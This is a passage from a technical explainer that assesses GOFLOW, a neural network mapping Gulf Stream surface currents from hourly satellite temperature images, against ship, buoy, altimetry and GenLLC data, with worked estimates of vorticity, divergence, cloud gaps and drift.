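### Ships in the Gulf Stream

The comparison with ship measurements tests whether what the network learned carries over to the real ocean, which the simulation can't test. According to the University of Rhode Island, GOFLOW matched existing measurement techniques in the Gulf Stream and revealed much finer detail. That is encouraging, but the university gives no figures, and the claim of agreement needs different evidence from the claim of finer detail.

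In the Gulf Stream, agreement between a map and a ship's measurements mostly reflects one very strong current. Suppose that, along a ship's track, the main current varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and the small eddies add 0.15 m/s. A map with the main current exactly right and no small eddies would have a correlation of 0.96 with the ship's measurements. If the map instead showed small eddies of realistic strength in random places, the correlation would still be 0.92. To test the fine detail, the team would need to subtract a smoothed version of the current from both the map and the ship's data, then compare what is left.

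Even a perfect map would differ somewhat from a ship's readings, because the two cover different areas and times. Teledyne Marine's *25 Years and Counting* describes current profiles from the container ship Oleander, which crosses the Gulf Stream every week at 15 knots and measures currents to within a few centimetres per second. At 15 knots, a ship crosses a 2.9 km pixel in about six minutes. It measures the current along a thin line through the pixel, while GOFLOW estimates one velocity for the whole pixel from images spanning two hours. A small internal wave that passes under the ship during those six minutes would affect the ship's reading much more than the map.

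The ship also takes 3.6 hours to cross 100 km, so each part of its track has to be compared with the map for that hour. Using a single map for the whole track would add errors wherever a front had moved.

GOFLOW maps currents at the surface, but a profiler on a ship's hull usually can't measure the top 10 m or so. By the formula given earlier, at a front of 0.2°C per kilometre that extends below 20 m, the surface current is 0.11 m/s faster than the current at 20 m. Wind can add to the difference. If the instrument contributes another 0.03 m/s and the mismatch in time and area 0.05 m/s, a perfect map would differ from the ship's data by about 0.12 m/s at that front. A difference of this size would be no reason to reject GOFLOW, and a much smaller one might be partly due to chance.

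A single track also can't give the full vorticity. A ship sailing east measures how the current changes from west to east, but vorticity also depends on how the current changes from south to north. Two ships sailing side by side would measure both.

### What AVISO can confirm

AVISO's currents come from sea surface height, so they are independent of both the temperature images and the simulation. A comparison with AVISO should reveal whether GOFLOW has learned to make all fronts too weak or has reversed a large eddy's spin.

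AVISO's maps are too coarse to check GOFLOW's small eddies. The University of Rhode Island shows an hourly GOFLOW map beside an AVISO map built from a 10-day average, and the GOFLOW map has far more detail, but a map with invented eddies would too. A fair comparison would require smoothing GOFLOW's maps to AVISO's effective resolution of about 150 km and 15 days. This would remove the small eddies whether they were real or not, so agreement with AVISO would not show whether GOFLOW had mapped them correctly.

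Differences between the unsmoothed maps are hard to interpret too. Suppose the Gulf Stream has a peak speed of 2 m/s and a bell-shaped profile with a standard deviation of 40 km. If it shifts sideways with a standard deviation of 30 km during the averaging period, the peak in the average falls to 1.6 m/s. An hourly map showing a peak of 2 m/s would be correct, even though that peak was 25 percent faster than AVISO's. Cloud also complicates the smoothing, because a 15-day average of GOFLOW's maps includes only the clear hours.

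### The independent test still to be done

GOFLOW appears to have had little outside evaluation since it was published in April 2026. In August, Martin and colleagues said its divergence was noisier than in their own maps. They cited the GOFLOW team's 2025 preprint and did not rerun the network. Their maps also cover the seas around southern Africa rather than the Gulf Stream.

The intercomparison by Wu and colleagues would be a good model for a proper test. It covers the North Atlantic from July 2023 to April 2024 and uses 176 drifting buoys. They interpolated the maps to the time and place of each hourly buoy velocity, calculated the errors in one-degree squares, and reported them separately for the shelf, the Gulf Stream and the calm open ocean. The Gulf Stream supplied 163,643 of the hourly measurements. There, the product 4DvarQG had errors 4 to 5 percent lower than the others, but in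 the open ocean its errors were only slightly lower than those of another product, MIOST. A single score for the whole region would have hidden this difference, because 74 percent of the data came from the open ocean.

They also released virtual buoys into each set of maps and measured how far these drifted from 164 real ones. For about the first four days, 4DvarQG showed the largest improvement over the standard altimetry maps. At longer times, all three new products did worse than the standard maps. Rosquete-Estevez and colleagues explain that maps with good velocities can still do badly on this test because, if a map puts the centre of an eddy slightly out of place, a virtual buoy may escape while the real one stays trapped. GOFLOW could be tested the same way over short clear spells, but cloud would often cut the tracks short.

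The filtering would need to change for GOFLOW. In the Arctic study, the researchers filtered out buoy motions with periods shorter than 36 hours and averaged the rest by day, which suited daily maps but would remove much of the detail an hourly map is supposed to add. Every product should also be tested on the same clear-sky hours. ESA's results provide only a rough target because some products have 43,880 comparison points and others about 52,000. In the Gulf Stream, NeurOST's errors were 0.223 m/s for the eastward current and 0.233 m/s for the northward current. GOFLOW's should be smaller if its hourly detail is accurate at the buoys' positions.

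Buoys follow the current at about 15 m, so they have the same depth problem as the ships. Coastal radar avoids it by measuring the top half-metre. It also maps a whole area every hour, so it can test the shape and position of eddies. But radars with enough range to reach the Gulf Stream often have grids as coarse as 6 km, which would miss the smallest eddies. The best place for a radar test would be the south-eastern United States, where the Gulf Stream runs close enough to shore for radar to reach it. *Impact of geophysical fields on Deep Learning-based Lagrangian drift simulations* (2026) cites a global collection of velocities from buoys, radar and ships, which could save much of the work of assembling the data.

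A newer method could extend such tests offshore. Almar (2026), in *Ocean surface currents directly imaged from space*, tracked surface waves in pairs of optical satellite images and calculated kilometre-scale currents from the waves' movement. This method doesn't depend on temperature patterns or LLC4320. A few clear scenes over the Gulf Stream, taken in the same hour as GOES images, would show whether GOFLOW puts small eddies in the right places.

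The test should include a summer and a winter other than the one in LLC4320. The Kuroshio would be a sensible next region, followed by the Agulhas, which is harder. The team should fix the network's weights before any of these tests, because adjusting them after seeing the buoy data would make those data part of the training.

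## Reading eddies, fronts and vertical motion from the maps

Cowing reproduces the GOFLOW map of 13 April 2023. One panel lays the Gulf Stream's currents over the satellite's sea surface temperatures, and others show vorticity and divergence, each divided by f. According to the caption, the Gulf Stream's velocities closely match the temperature pattern. This match is weak evidence of accuracy, because the network inferred the currents from that pattern.

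The vorticity panel outlines the Gulf Stream and the eddies around it. North of the core of an eastward current, the water slows with distance from the core, so a raft there turns anticlockwise. In the northern hemisphere, oceanographers call this spin cyclonic because it has the same sense as the Earth's rotation, and they call clockwise spin anticyclonic. If the speed drops from 1.8 m/s to zero over 40 km, the vorticity is 0.5f. South of the core the vorticity has the opposite sign, so an accurate map should show the stream as two long, adjacent bands of opposite sign.

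The Gulf Stream should nearly disappear from the divergence panel, because a broad current in geostrophic balance has almost no divergence. That leaves thin lines along fronts, ripples from internal waves, and noise.

### A current that turns once in 19 hours

An inset in the same figure follows the current at one point for 30 hours. The current varies strongly, and the caption attributes this to inertial oscillations, the circling motion that a gust of wind leaves behind. Once the water is moving, the Earth's rotation keeps deflecting it to the right, so in the northern hemisphere it travels clockwise in a circle. For water moving at speed U,

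period = 2π/f  and  radius = U/f

At 38 degrees north, the inertial period is 19.4 hours, and water moving at 0.2 m/s travels in a circle with a radius of 2.2 km. Altimetry maps can't show this motion because it hardly tilts the sea surface and because a ten-day average spans about 12 circuits, which cancel out.

Thermal images can show inertial currents because the temperature pattern moves in a circle with the water. At 0.2 m/s, the pattern moves only about 1.4 km between the first and third images, which is less than a pixel at this latitude. On a moderate front, noise at a single pixel can look like a current of 0.18 m/s, nearly as large as the real one. But inertial currents usually vary little over tens of kilometres, so the network can use many pixels that shift together. Using a hundred pixels would cut independent errors tenfold, to about 0.02 m/s.

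The oscillation is probably the best evidence in the figure that GOFLOW tracks movement. A front looks much the same whichever way the wind has pushed it, so a network that only associated shapes with currents would give a nearly constant current. The oscillation is also unlikely to be just a product of training, because the inertial currents in LLC4320 are too weak. GOFLOW may well underestimate these currents.

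But thirty hours covers only one and a half circuits, and it takes about 100 hours of data to tell a 19.4-hour cycle from a 24-hour one. This matters because some errors follow the sun's daily cycle, including false fronts from daytime warming and slips in the satellite's pointing as sunlight heats it unevenly. If the images slipped by 0.36 km an hour, they would add a false current of 0.1 m/s everywhere. The water's own spin, ζ, also changes the period, because the circling rate is roughly f + ζ/2. Where ζ is −0.4f, one circuit takes about 24 hours. The direction of turning is a better clue than the period, because an inertial current turns clockwise by about 19 degrees an hour at nearly constant speed, and a false current from warming would not be expected to do that.

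### What theory and simulations predicted

According to the press release that Cowing reprints, small, intense currents have statistical signatures that only simulations had documented before GOFLOW measured them. Tel Aviv University says these currents occur at scales below 30 km and links them to sharp temperature gradients, converging currents and vertical motion. Martin and colleagues note that field campaigns had already studied convergence at particular fronts. GOFLOW's advance is therefore that it covers a whole region.

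One expected signature is that the strongest spin should be cyclonic. Converging water spins faster, as a skater does when pulling in her arms. If friction and the tilting of the flow are small,

d(f + ζ)/dt = −(f + ζ) δ

Suppose water at 38 degrees north starts with no spin relative to the Earth and converges at a rate of 0.1f. Its vorticity reaches 1.2f after one day and 3.7f after two. If the water spreads at the same rate, its vorticity falls to −0.54f after one day and −0.79f after two, and can never fall below −f. A region with both converging and spreading water should therefore contain a few patches of very strong cyclonic spin and much more water with moderate anticyclonic spin.

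The convergence occurs at fronts, where neighbouring eddies squeeze warm and cold water together. A strain equal to f, acting straight across a front, doubles its temperature gradient in a little over four hours. The sharper front is no longer in balance with the current along it, so surface water flows from the warm side to the cold side and sinks there, while water rises on the warm side. Oceanographers call this process frontogenesis. The cold side is also cyclonic, so strong convergence and cyclonic spin should occur together in a narrow line, with weaker spreading on the warm, anticyclonic side.

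The joint distribution of vorticity and strain brings these predictions together. To make one, a researcher plots every pixel on a graph with vorticity along the bottom and strain up the side. The core of an eddy that turns like a solid wheel has vorticity but no strain, so it lies along the bottom. At a straight front where the flow varies only across the front,

σ² = ζ² + δ²

Without divergence, a front's strain equals the size of its vorticity, so the front lies on a diagonal line in a plot of strain against vorticity. If vorticity ζ = f and divergence δ = −0.5f, strain is 1.12f and the front lies just above the line. Strongly converging fronts should therefore appear above the diagonal on the cyclonic side.

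LLC4320 has this pattern. In its waters south-west of South Africa, at 53 m depth, Yaradoddi and colleagues found that the points stretched along both diagonals, with a longer tail on the cyclonic side that reached a vorticity of about f. The skewness of the vorticity, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, was 0.35. In their satellite-based maps of the seas around southern Africa, Martin and colleagues found the strongest convergence above the diagonals.

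A similar pattern in GOFLOW's maps would be encouraging, but the network could also have learned it from its training simulation, LLC4320. The network that Yaradoddi and colleagues trained on the same simulation slightly exaggerated the skewness, giving 0.42. Running GOFLOW on mirror images of the Gulf Stream could separate the two explanations, because every real eddy would appear to spin the other way. The extremes would become mostly anticyclonic if the network tracked movement, but stay cyclonic if they came from training. The weights in *Codebase for training GOFLOW* are enough for this test, although mirrored fronts would have warm water on the wrong side, which might make the network less accurate. Anyone can also plot the joint distribution from the satellite results in *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set*, which include vorticity, divergence and strain.

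### From convergence to sinking water

If the divergence δ is the same from the surface to a depth H, the vertical velocity at that depth is

w = δH

A negative w means sinking. With convergence of 0.5f through the top 10 m at 38 degrees north, w is −4.5 × 10⁻⁴ m/s, or about 39 m a day downwards. This convergence is strong but realistic, since the maps of Martin and colleagues show divergences of this size at scales of about 10 km.

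A surface map gives δ but not H, and the vertical speed depends equally on both. If convergence of 0.5f decreased steadily to zero at 10 m, water at that depth would sink at 19 m a day. If it continued unchanged to 50 m, water at that depth would sink at 194 m a day. GOFLOW's divergence can therefore show where water is probably sinking, but estimating how fast it sinks requires an assumption about how deep the convergence extends.

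Ventrella and colleagues show how far down such an assumption can work. In their simulation of the Mediterranean, which has a 500 m grid, they fitted a linear formula for each of 16 depths. Each formula estimates vertical velocity at its depth from the horizontal currents at 11 m in a seven-by-seven square of grid points. They didn't build the equation above into the formulas, but the fitted coefficients roughly matched those normally used to calculate divergence from neighbouring points. The table shows the share of the variation in vertical velocity that the formulas explained on a winter day in two regions outside the one used for fitting.

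| Depth | Alboran Sea | Open sea further east |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 m | 92% | 92% |
| 21 m | 96% | 96% |
| 37 m | 89% | 85% |
| 71 m | 55% | 40% |
| 117 m | 18% | 20% |

The estimates get worse with depth because vertical motion becomes less correlated with motion near the surface. Outside the Alboran Sea, the correlation with vertical velocity at 11 m fell to 0.5 by about 80 m. Accuracy also varied with the season. In the eastern region, the surface mixed layer was typically 11 m deep from late May to late October, compared with 34 m in the rest of the year. During the shallow-layer months, the winter formula did worse at 71 m than assuming the regional average everywhere. Models fitted to a summer day performed poorly all year. If the Gulf Stream region behaves similarly, GOFLOW's divergence will be a much better guide to vertical motion in winter than in summer, when the thermal images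 are also at their worst.

### How small velocity errors become large divergence errors

Divergence depends on differences between neighbouring velocities, which are often much smaller than the velocities themselves. On a grid with spacing Δ, the usual estimate is

δ ≈ (u_east − u_west)/2Δ + (v_north − v_south)/2Δ

If each of the four velocities has an independent random error of typical size ε, the error in δ is ε/Δ. With ε = 0.05 m/s and Δ = 2 km, this is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per second, or 0.28f. A velocity error of 0.05 m/s would be very good for a current map, but the resulting error in δ is about three times the typical divergence at 53 m in the simulated waters that Yaradoddi and colleagues studied. An error in δ of this size throughout the top 10 m would create false vertical motion of about 22 m a day.

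When Ventrella and colleagues added independent noise of less than 2 mm/s to the currents, their formula explained 12 to 14 percent less of the vertical motion. With noise of 6 to 8 mm/s, it was less accurate at every depth than using the regional average. Their 500 m grid makes the problem four times as severe as a 2 km grid would. They cite an earlier network, by He and Mahadevan, that lost much less accuracy because its training data contained noise. The two tests used different scores, but the result suggests that a network can learn to tolerate noise, though it loses the finest detail.

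GOFLOW's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a U-Net calculates neighbouring velocities from overlapping parts of the images. If errors two grid spacings apart have a correlation ρ, the divergence error becomes

(ε/Δ) √(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.9 lowers the error from 0.28f to 0.09f, and 0.99 lowers it to 0.03f. For example, the network that Yaradoddi and colleagues trained had a velocity error at 53 m of 0.046 m/s in each component on a 2 km grid. Independent errors of that size would produce a divergence error of 0.23f, but the actual error was 0.067f.

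This comparison makes the network look somewhat better than it is. A map with zero divergence everywhere would have had an error of 0.090f, and the network's error was only about a quarter lower. Smooth errors can also be more misleading than speckle. If GOFLOW overestimates convergence along the whole length of a front, neighbouring errors are similar and together look like a real feature.

Smoothing greatly reduces speckle, the error that is independent from pixel to pixel. Averaging the velocities over blocks of three by three pixels cuts this error to a third and triples the grid spacing, so the divergence error falls ninefold, from 0.28f to 0.03f. A line of convergence 2 km wide would weaken from 0.5f to 0.17f, but its signal-to-noise ratio would triple. The same smoothing does very little to reduce errors that extend over 10 km.

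It may also remove much of the divergence that researchers want to measure. Almar reports that the divergence of fronts and internal waves is concentrated at scales below 5 km, which is finer than either GOES-East or LLC4320 can properly resolve. If this holds in the Gulf Stream, GOFLOW's maps will miss most of the divergence even when they show the larger fronts correctly.

### Is this a direct measurement?

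Tel Aviv University calls GOFLOW's maps the first direct satellite measurements of divergence, but "direct" is doubtful because a network trained on a simulation infers the divergence. "First" is also doubtful, because divergence can be calculated from any map of both velocity components. Researchers could have calculated it from tracked temperature patterns in the 1980s, although noise and coarse patches would have made the result nearly useless. It is more defensible to say that GOFLOW gave the first hourly, regional maps of divergence detailed enough to study small fronts.

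Almar, whose work appeared five months after GOFLOW's, claims the first direct satellite imaging of kilometre-scale surface currents. Almar writes in the abstract that no satellite had directly imaged the currents behind the familiar temperature and colour patterns, which implies that inferring currents from those patterns is not direct imaging. Tracking surface waves is arguably more direct, because the current changes how fast the waves travel, but it still requires a physical model of the waves.

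More importantly, the images give the network a measurable signal of at least part of the divergence. Along a straight front, with x along it and y across it, squeezing makes the temperature gradient grow at the rate −∂v/∂y. If that rate is 0.5f, a gradient of 0.2°C per kilometre increases to 0.28°C per kilometre in the two hours between the first and third images. That change of 0.08°C per kilometre is about twice the noise left after averaging over ten pixels along the front, which is about 0.04°C per kilometre.

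But divergence also includes ∂u/∂x, the stretching along the front, which does not change the temperature pattern of a straight, uniform front. If the squeezed water escapes along the front, the divergence is zero and nothing sinks, but if none escapes, the divergence is −0.5f and the water at 10 m sinks at 39 m a day. The images would look the same in both cases, so GOFLOW has to infer the divergence from bends in the front, nearby eddies and the typical behavior of simulated fronts. A front can also converge without sharpening if mixing widens it as fast as the flow narrows it. In that case the network depends even more on what it learned from LLC4320.

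Wind data might help GOFLOW. When Yaradoddi and colleagues removed wind from their network's inputs, the correlation between its surface divergence and the simulation's fell from 0.87 to 0.61. GOFLOW's sequence of images may partly make up for its lack of wind data.

### Internal waves

Internal waves make it harder to judge GOFLOW's divergence because they can resemble noise. Internal waves are slow undulations of the layers inside the ocean, and many form when tides push water over ridges and slopes. Surface water converges over one part of a wave and spreads over another. A wave with currents of 0.1 m/s and a wavelength of 150 km has a peak divergence of only 0.05f, but at a wavelength of 20 km the same currents give 0.35f, as much as a strong front.

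In the LLC4320 simulation, Yaradoddi and colleagues found that 63 percent of the variance in divergence at 53 m came from motions with periods under 13 hours, mainly internal tides and other internal waves. For vorticity, 64 percent of the variance came from periods longer than two days. These figures come from 12 points in one region, and the simulation's tides are too strong, so waves may account for less of the divergence variance in the real ocean. Even so, a single hourly map of divergence may contain more wave motion than frontal circulation.

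Whether convergence comes from a tidal wave or a front matters for estimates of heat and carbon transport. A tidal wave that moves water downwards at a peak rate of 39 m a day takes it down by about 6 m, then brings it back up. A front that keeps water sinking at that rate for a whole day takes it down 39 m, perhaps out of the mixed layer. Counting every patch of convergence in an hourly map as downward transport would therefore give far too high a total.

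GOFLOW may not reproduce the waves faithfully. In earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, a U-Net that inferred divergence from sea surface height tended to suppress the waves' contribution (described in Wang, Uncu and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling Internal Tides from Balanced Motions with Deep Learning*). GOFLOW's spectral loss might counteract that tendency, but it could also produce ripples in the wrong places.

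Hourly maps offer a way to separate waves from slower motion, which SWOT's 21-day repeat does not. Averaging over 25 hours removes most of the tide, but the average has to follow the water. A front in a current of 0.5 m/s travels 45 km in that time and would blur if averaged at fixed points. The averaging also needs a long spell without cloud. If GOFLOW's velocities are accurate enough, they could also help separate waves from slower motion in SWOT's data. In an idealised simulation, Wang and colleagues, including GOFLOW co-author Srinivasan, found that surface velocity was far more useful than height or temperature for revealing internal tides.

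### The comparison with maps off southern Africa

When Martin and colleagues called GOFLOW's divergence noisier than their own, they also reported that it had weaker spreading at anticyclonic fronts. Their system, GenLLC, combines temperature images with sea surface height, so it has evidence about the currents that GOFLOW lacks. The criticism about spreading is the more serious one, because frontogenesis predicts spreading on the anticyclonic side of a front. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the expected pattern as convergence with anticyclonic spin, the reverse of the usual account, but their criticism of GOFLOW fits the usual one.)

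Some of the extra noise may be real motion. GenLLC maps 12-hour averages at a depth of 15 m, and its training data exclude motions faster than 1.1f. The 12-hour averaging alone removes about 96 percent of the main lunar tide's amplitude. GOFLOW maps the surface each hour and was trained on data that include tides, so its divergence should look rougher even if both maps are accurate.

Waves don't explain the weak spreading so easily, since their convergence and spreading should roughly cancel over many maps. Noise could explain it. Researchers identify anticyclonic fronts by their vorticity and strain, and errors in either quantity mix ordinary water into the group, which pulls its average divergence towards zero. GOFLOW may also miss spreading on the warm side because the spreading is broader than convergence and changes the temperature pattern less. Fronts in the Gulf Stream may also behave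 somewhat differently from those off southern Africa.

GenLLC's maps can't be treated as the truth either, because they rely on the same simulation as GOFLOW and nobody has checked their divergence against measured currents at these scales. On present evidence, GenLLC's divergence is probably more reliable for slowly changing fronts, because GenLLC uses more kinds of data and averages out fast motion. GOFLOW has the advantage for changes within a day, such as inertial oscillations, which a 12-hour average weakens by about half.

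## Working around cloud and choosing a current map

GOFLOW can follow currents from hour to hour only while the satellite has a clear view of the water. Ocean cloud cover can reach 68 percent, according to Zhao, Goh and colleagues in *Multi-satellite U-Net for high-resolution sea surface temperature reconstruction* (2025).

Each GOFLOW map needs three usable images in a row, so cloud blocks a larger share of maps than of single images. With 68 percent cloud, a given pixel is clear 32 percent of the time. If cloud varied at random from hour to hour, the pixel would be clear in all three images only 0.32³, or 3 percent, of the time. Real cloud is more persistent. If a clear pixel has a 90 percent chance of still being clear an hour later, all three images are clear 26 percent of the time. But persistence also lengthens the gaps. A slow-moving weather system can hide an area for three days,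 long enough for a small eddy to form and disappear unseen.

Cloud also spoils the velocity estimates beside a gap. A U-Net calculates each velocity from a wide area and requires a value in every pixel, so a user must fill the cloudy ones. Filling them with a constant would create a sharp false front that moves with the cloud. Discarding the velocities near the gap is safer but makes the gap larger. A 20 km margin around a round gap 50 km across more than triples its area.

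Cloud is a particular problem over the Gulf Stream in winter, when cold air from North America blows over the warm water and often forms sheets of low cloud. Winter is also when submesoscale flows are strongest and temperature contrasts are easiest to see.

A long record of GOFLOW maps will also over-represent fair weather. Suppose the wind drives a surface current of 0.05 m/s under clear skies and 0.15 m/s under cloud, and the sky is clear 40 percent of the time. The true average would be 0.11 m/s, but the maps would average 0.05 m/s. Once the sky clears, GOFLOW can map the circling currents that a storm leaves behind, but it can't show how the storm started them.

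### Filling gaps in the temperature images

One remedy is to estimate the missing temperatures and then run GOFLOW as usual. Zhao and colleagues built a network called MUSE (Multi-satellite U-Net for SST Estimation) that could make those estimates. It takes eight sets of satellite temperatures at six-hour intervals and estimates a complete map for the middle of that period. Clouds move, so water hidden at noon may be visible at 6 p.m. MUSE also uses microwave measurements, which can be made through cloud but have pixels about 25 km wide. It starts with the microwave temperature in each cloudy pixel and adds finer detail based on the infrared images.

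Zhao and colleagues trained MUSE on LLC4320, using real cloud masks to hide parts of the simulated sea. On two months of held-out simulation, its typical error was 0.035°C, compared with 0.080°C for a version that used only infrared data. In one cloudy part of the Indian Ocean, the infrared-only version overestimated the temperature of a cold eddy, about 50 km wide, by 0.5°C. The full version avoided this error because an eddy of that size is visible even in coarse microwave data.

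MUSE was less accurate on real satellite images. When the team hid clear parts of the images and used MUSE to restore them, the average error was about 0.16°C. For features smaller than 25 km, the correlation with the hidden temperatures was 0.74, compared with 0.95 in the simulation. These results may overstate MUSE's accuracy because the test replaced microwave data with a coarse daily product that blends several sources, which may have included infrared measurements of the hidden water.

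The errors matter more for mapping currents than for mapping temperature. MUSE's typical error in the temperature gradient was 0.033°C per kilometre on real images. That is small compared with a front of 0.2°C per kilometre, but three times the gradient of the faint filament in the earlier examples. Filled images also contain no direct measurement of movement under the cloud. If MUSE's error in a front's position grew by a kilometre from one hour to the next, GOFLOW could map the shift as a current of 0.28 m/s.

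MUSE couldn't supply GOFLOW's images in its current form, because its maps are six hours apart and GOFLOW needs them hourly. It also makes no estimate for tiles that are more than 75 percent cloudy, and each tile is about 280 km across, so the longest gaps would remain. A version for GOFLOW should include the amount of cloud with each temperature, because cloudiness predicted MUSE's errors well in a Pacific test region. Its rank correlation with the errors was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the disagreement between MUSE's overlapping estimates.

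### Adding sea surface height

Radar altimeters work through cloud, so their measurements can keep large eddies in the right place when the temperature images are blank. 4DVarNet, the method in *Inversion of sea surface currents from satellite-derived SST-SSH synergies with 4DVarNets*, combines both kinds of data. In simplified form, it looks for the complete map x that minimises

‖y − Hx‖² + λ‖x − Φ(x)‖²

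Here y is the set of observations, and H picks out the values in x at the observed points. The first term penalises maps that don't fit the data. Φ is a network that learns to leave realistic maps almost unchanged, so the second term penalises unrealistic maps. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A second network learns to reach a good solution in a few steps.

NeurOST's simpler method uses a neural network, trained on past observations, to turn altimetry and temperature data into a complete daily map of sea surface height. It then calculates the currents from that map with the geostrophic formula.

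That formula works well for large currents. *Learning of Sea Surface Height Interpolation from Multi-variate Simulated Satellite Observations* (2023) compared geostrophic and total surface currents in a data-corrected ocean model of the Gulf Stream. The typical difference was 6.6 cm/s eastward and 6.1 cm/s northward, while the currents varied by 37 and 34 cm/s, so geostrophy missed only about 3 percent of the variance. However, the model's grid spacing was about 8 km, too coarse for the small fronts where the formula fails.

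Both methods produce a single best estimate, and Martin and colleagues point out that such estimates are too smooth wherever the data don't determine the small features. Adding height data therefore fills the gaps but may remove the detail that GOFLOW is meant to capture.

### GenLLC: many possible oceans instead of one average

GenLLC, which Martin and colleagues presented in August 2026, avoids this blurring by generating several complete maps that each look realistic and roughly fit the observations. The spread among the maps shows how uncertain the answer is in each place. Where they agree, the data probably determine the answer.

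GenLLC is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, a computer adds random noise to maps from LLC4320, and the network learns to remove it. To generate a new map, the computer starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps. Without further guidance, this would produce a plausible but imaginary ocean, so each step also moves the map towards the satellite data:

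∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

Again x is the complete state and y the observations. The left side is the direction in which to change x to make it more probable, given the observations. The network supplies the first term on the right, which makes x more like LLC4320. The second term makes x fit the observations, and its effect is stronger where they are more precise. Different starting noise leads to different maps.

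Each state covers a square about 400 km wide in five 12-hour steps and includes height, temperature, salinity and currents. Generating two and a half days together helps with cloud, because seeing a front on one day limits where it can be on the next. SWOT and conventional altimeters supply detailed heights, and Meteosat supplies temperatures. Coarser products, including NeurOST, constrain the large features. GenLLC receives no direct measurements of current, so it infers the small-scale currents from height and temperature.

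The team applied GenLLC to two areas around southern Africa in 2024. The Agulhas Return Current contains a strong, meandering jet, while the Ring Path is a quieter area crossed by large eddies on their way into the Atlantic. Each GenLLC map is complete, but the record has gaps because the team kept only periods and places where SWOT had covered at least 15 percent of the pixels and Meteosat at least 30 percent. These thresholds excluded the cloudiest weather and left 204 cases in the Return Current and 191 in the Ring Path.

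### How well GenLLC did

Martin and colleagues first sampled held-out parts of LLC4320 as the satellites would have done, and compared GenLLC's maps with the simulated truth. A single GenLLC map had larger vorticity errors than a smooth altimetry map. As a set, however, GenLLC's maps scored better on the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ average |X − X′|

Here y is the true value, and X and X′ are values from two randomly chosen maps in the set. Lower scores are better. Suppose the eddy from the section on training has a true northward velocity of 0.5 m/s at one edge, and nothing indicates which way it spins. A blank map scores 0.5. If half the maps give +0.5 m/s and half give −0.5 m/s, the average error is also 0.5, but the second term subtracts 0.25, so the set scores 0.25. The set scores better than the blank map because it shows that there is an eddy, while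 the spread between its maps shows that the direction is unknown.

In a test with real data, the team hid some of the satellite measurements and tried to recover them. GenLLC's temperatures were clearly more accurate than those of the standard gridded product, but its heights were slightly less accurate than NeurOST's, perhaps because hiding a whole SWOT pass left large areas without detailed data.

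The team also compared GenLLC and NeurOST with drifting buoys in the Ring Path. NeurOST's currents were consistently too weak. GenLLC's were also too weak, but less so, and it reproduced the strongest currents better. NeurOST's point-by-point errors were still slightly smaller, because of the same displaced-eddy problem. Even after filtering, the buoy data included some wind-driven and inertial motion that GenLLC leaves out, so part of the disagreement isn't due to errors in GenLLC.

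### Energy passing between large and small eddies

Complete maps let Martin and colleagues calculate how much kinetic energy passes across a chosen scale ℓ:

Π = −ρ Σ S̄ᵢⱼ τᵢⱼ,  with τᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩ − ⟨uᵢ⟩⟨uⱼ⟩

The angle brackets are averages over a circle of diameter ℓ, ρ is the density of seawater, and S̄ᵢⱼ describes how the averaged flow stretches. The quantity τᵢⱼ measures the effect of motions that the averaging removes. Π is positive when energy passes to smaller scales and negative when it passes to larger ones. A gap anywhere in the circle spoils the averages, so GOFLOW's cloudy maps are poorly suited to this calculation.

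At scales larger than about 10 km, energy mostly passed from small motions to large ones. In the Ring Path, this transfer peaked at 3.5 microwatts per cubic metre in winter and spring, 40 percent more than in summer and autumn. In the Return Current, it peaked at about 30 microwatts per cubic metre. At scales smaller than about 10 km, energy passed towards the smallest motions, where it is eventually lost as heat. Fronts dominated the transfer in both directions. For example, water with strain above 0.4f covered 7.5 percent of the area but accounted for 25 percent of the energy passing from scales smaller than 20 km to larger ones.

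The transfer may help explain why large eddies in the Ring Path are strongest in summer. Their energy rose from 10 joules per cubic metre in early winter to 15 in summer, which corresponds to typical speeds rising from 0.14 to 0.17 m/s. The winter and spring transfer could have supplied roughly 10 joules per cubic metre, more than enough to account for the increase. But surface maps don't show how much of this energy went into deeper water, and one year of data isn't enough to establish a seasonal cycle.

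Two findings suggest that these results aren't just copies of LLC4320's behaviour, even though GenLLC was trained on that simulation. When the team left out the detailed SWOT and temperature data, the transfer weakened at small scales. With all the data, the upward transfer in the Ring Path was up to 70 percent stronger than in LLC4320. The real transfer could be larger still, because GenLLC underestimated the peak by up to 40 percent in the simulated test.

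GenLLC depends on LLC4320 wherever observations are missing, so it may repeat the simulation's errors there. It can also mistake internal waves for slower currents. The team filtered most of these waves out of the training data, but SWOT's heights contain them. They only slightly worsened the maps in a simulated test, but the problem would probably be worse in regions with stronger tides.

### Five maps compared

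The altimetry maps are updated daily, but the measurements behind them can be several days old. PacIOOS's *Geostrophic Sea Surface Velocity*, which distributes AVISO data for the Pacific islands, lists an average delay of two days and builds each map from the ten days of height measurements up to its date. If all ten days count equally, the average measurement is about a week old when the map arrives.

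| Map | New map every | Finest scale | Ageostrophic flow | Gaps | Delay | Stated uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOFLOW | Hour | Pixels of 2–3 km; real features somewhat larger | Yes, inferred | Wherever there is cloud | At least 1 hour; public maps date from 2023 | None listed in the public data record |
| AVISO | Day | About 150 km | No | None in the open ocean | About 2 days | Estimated mapping error |
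| NeurOST | Day | 90–120 km around southern Africa | No | None in the open ocean | At least as long as its altimeter data | Single estimate, no range |
| SWOT | Up to 21 days | Eddies about 10 km across | Not with the geostrophic formula | Outside its 120 km swaths | Days to weeks | Error estimate for each height |
| GenLLC | 12 hours | 5–10 km | Yes, but not fast waves | None within a case; many between cases | Past data only | Spread among its maps |

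### Search and rescue, and oil spills

Rescuers and spill-response teams need to know where something will drift over the next few hours or days. A common formula is

drift velocity = current + α × wind velocity

The Norwegian Meteorological Institute normally uses α = 0.03 for small surface buoys. A wind of 10 m/s then adds 0.3 m/s, or 26 km a day, while a current of 0.5 m/s adds 43 km. After a day, a search that used a perfect current map but ignored the wind could therefore start 26 km from the right place. The wind's effect depends on the object. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) describes the Leeway model, which uses statistics from drift experiments to estimate how the wind moves people, lifeboats and other objects.

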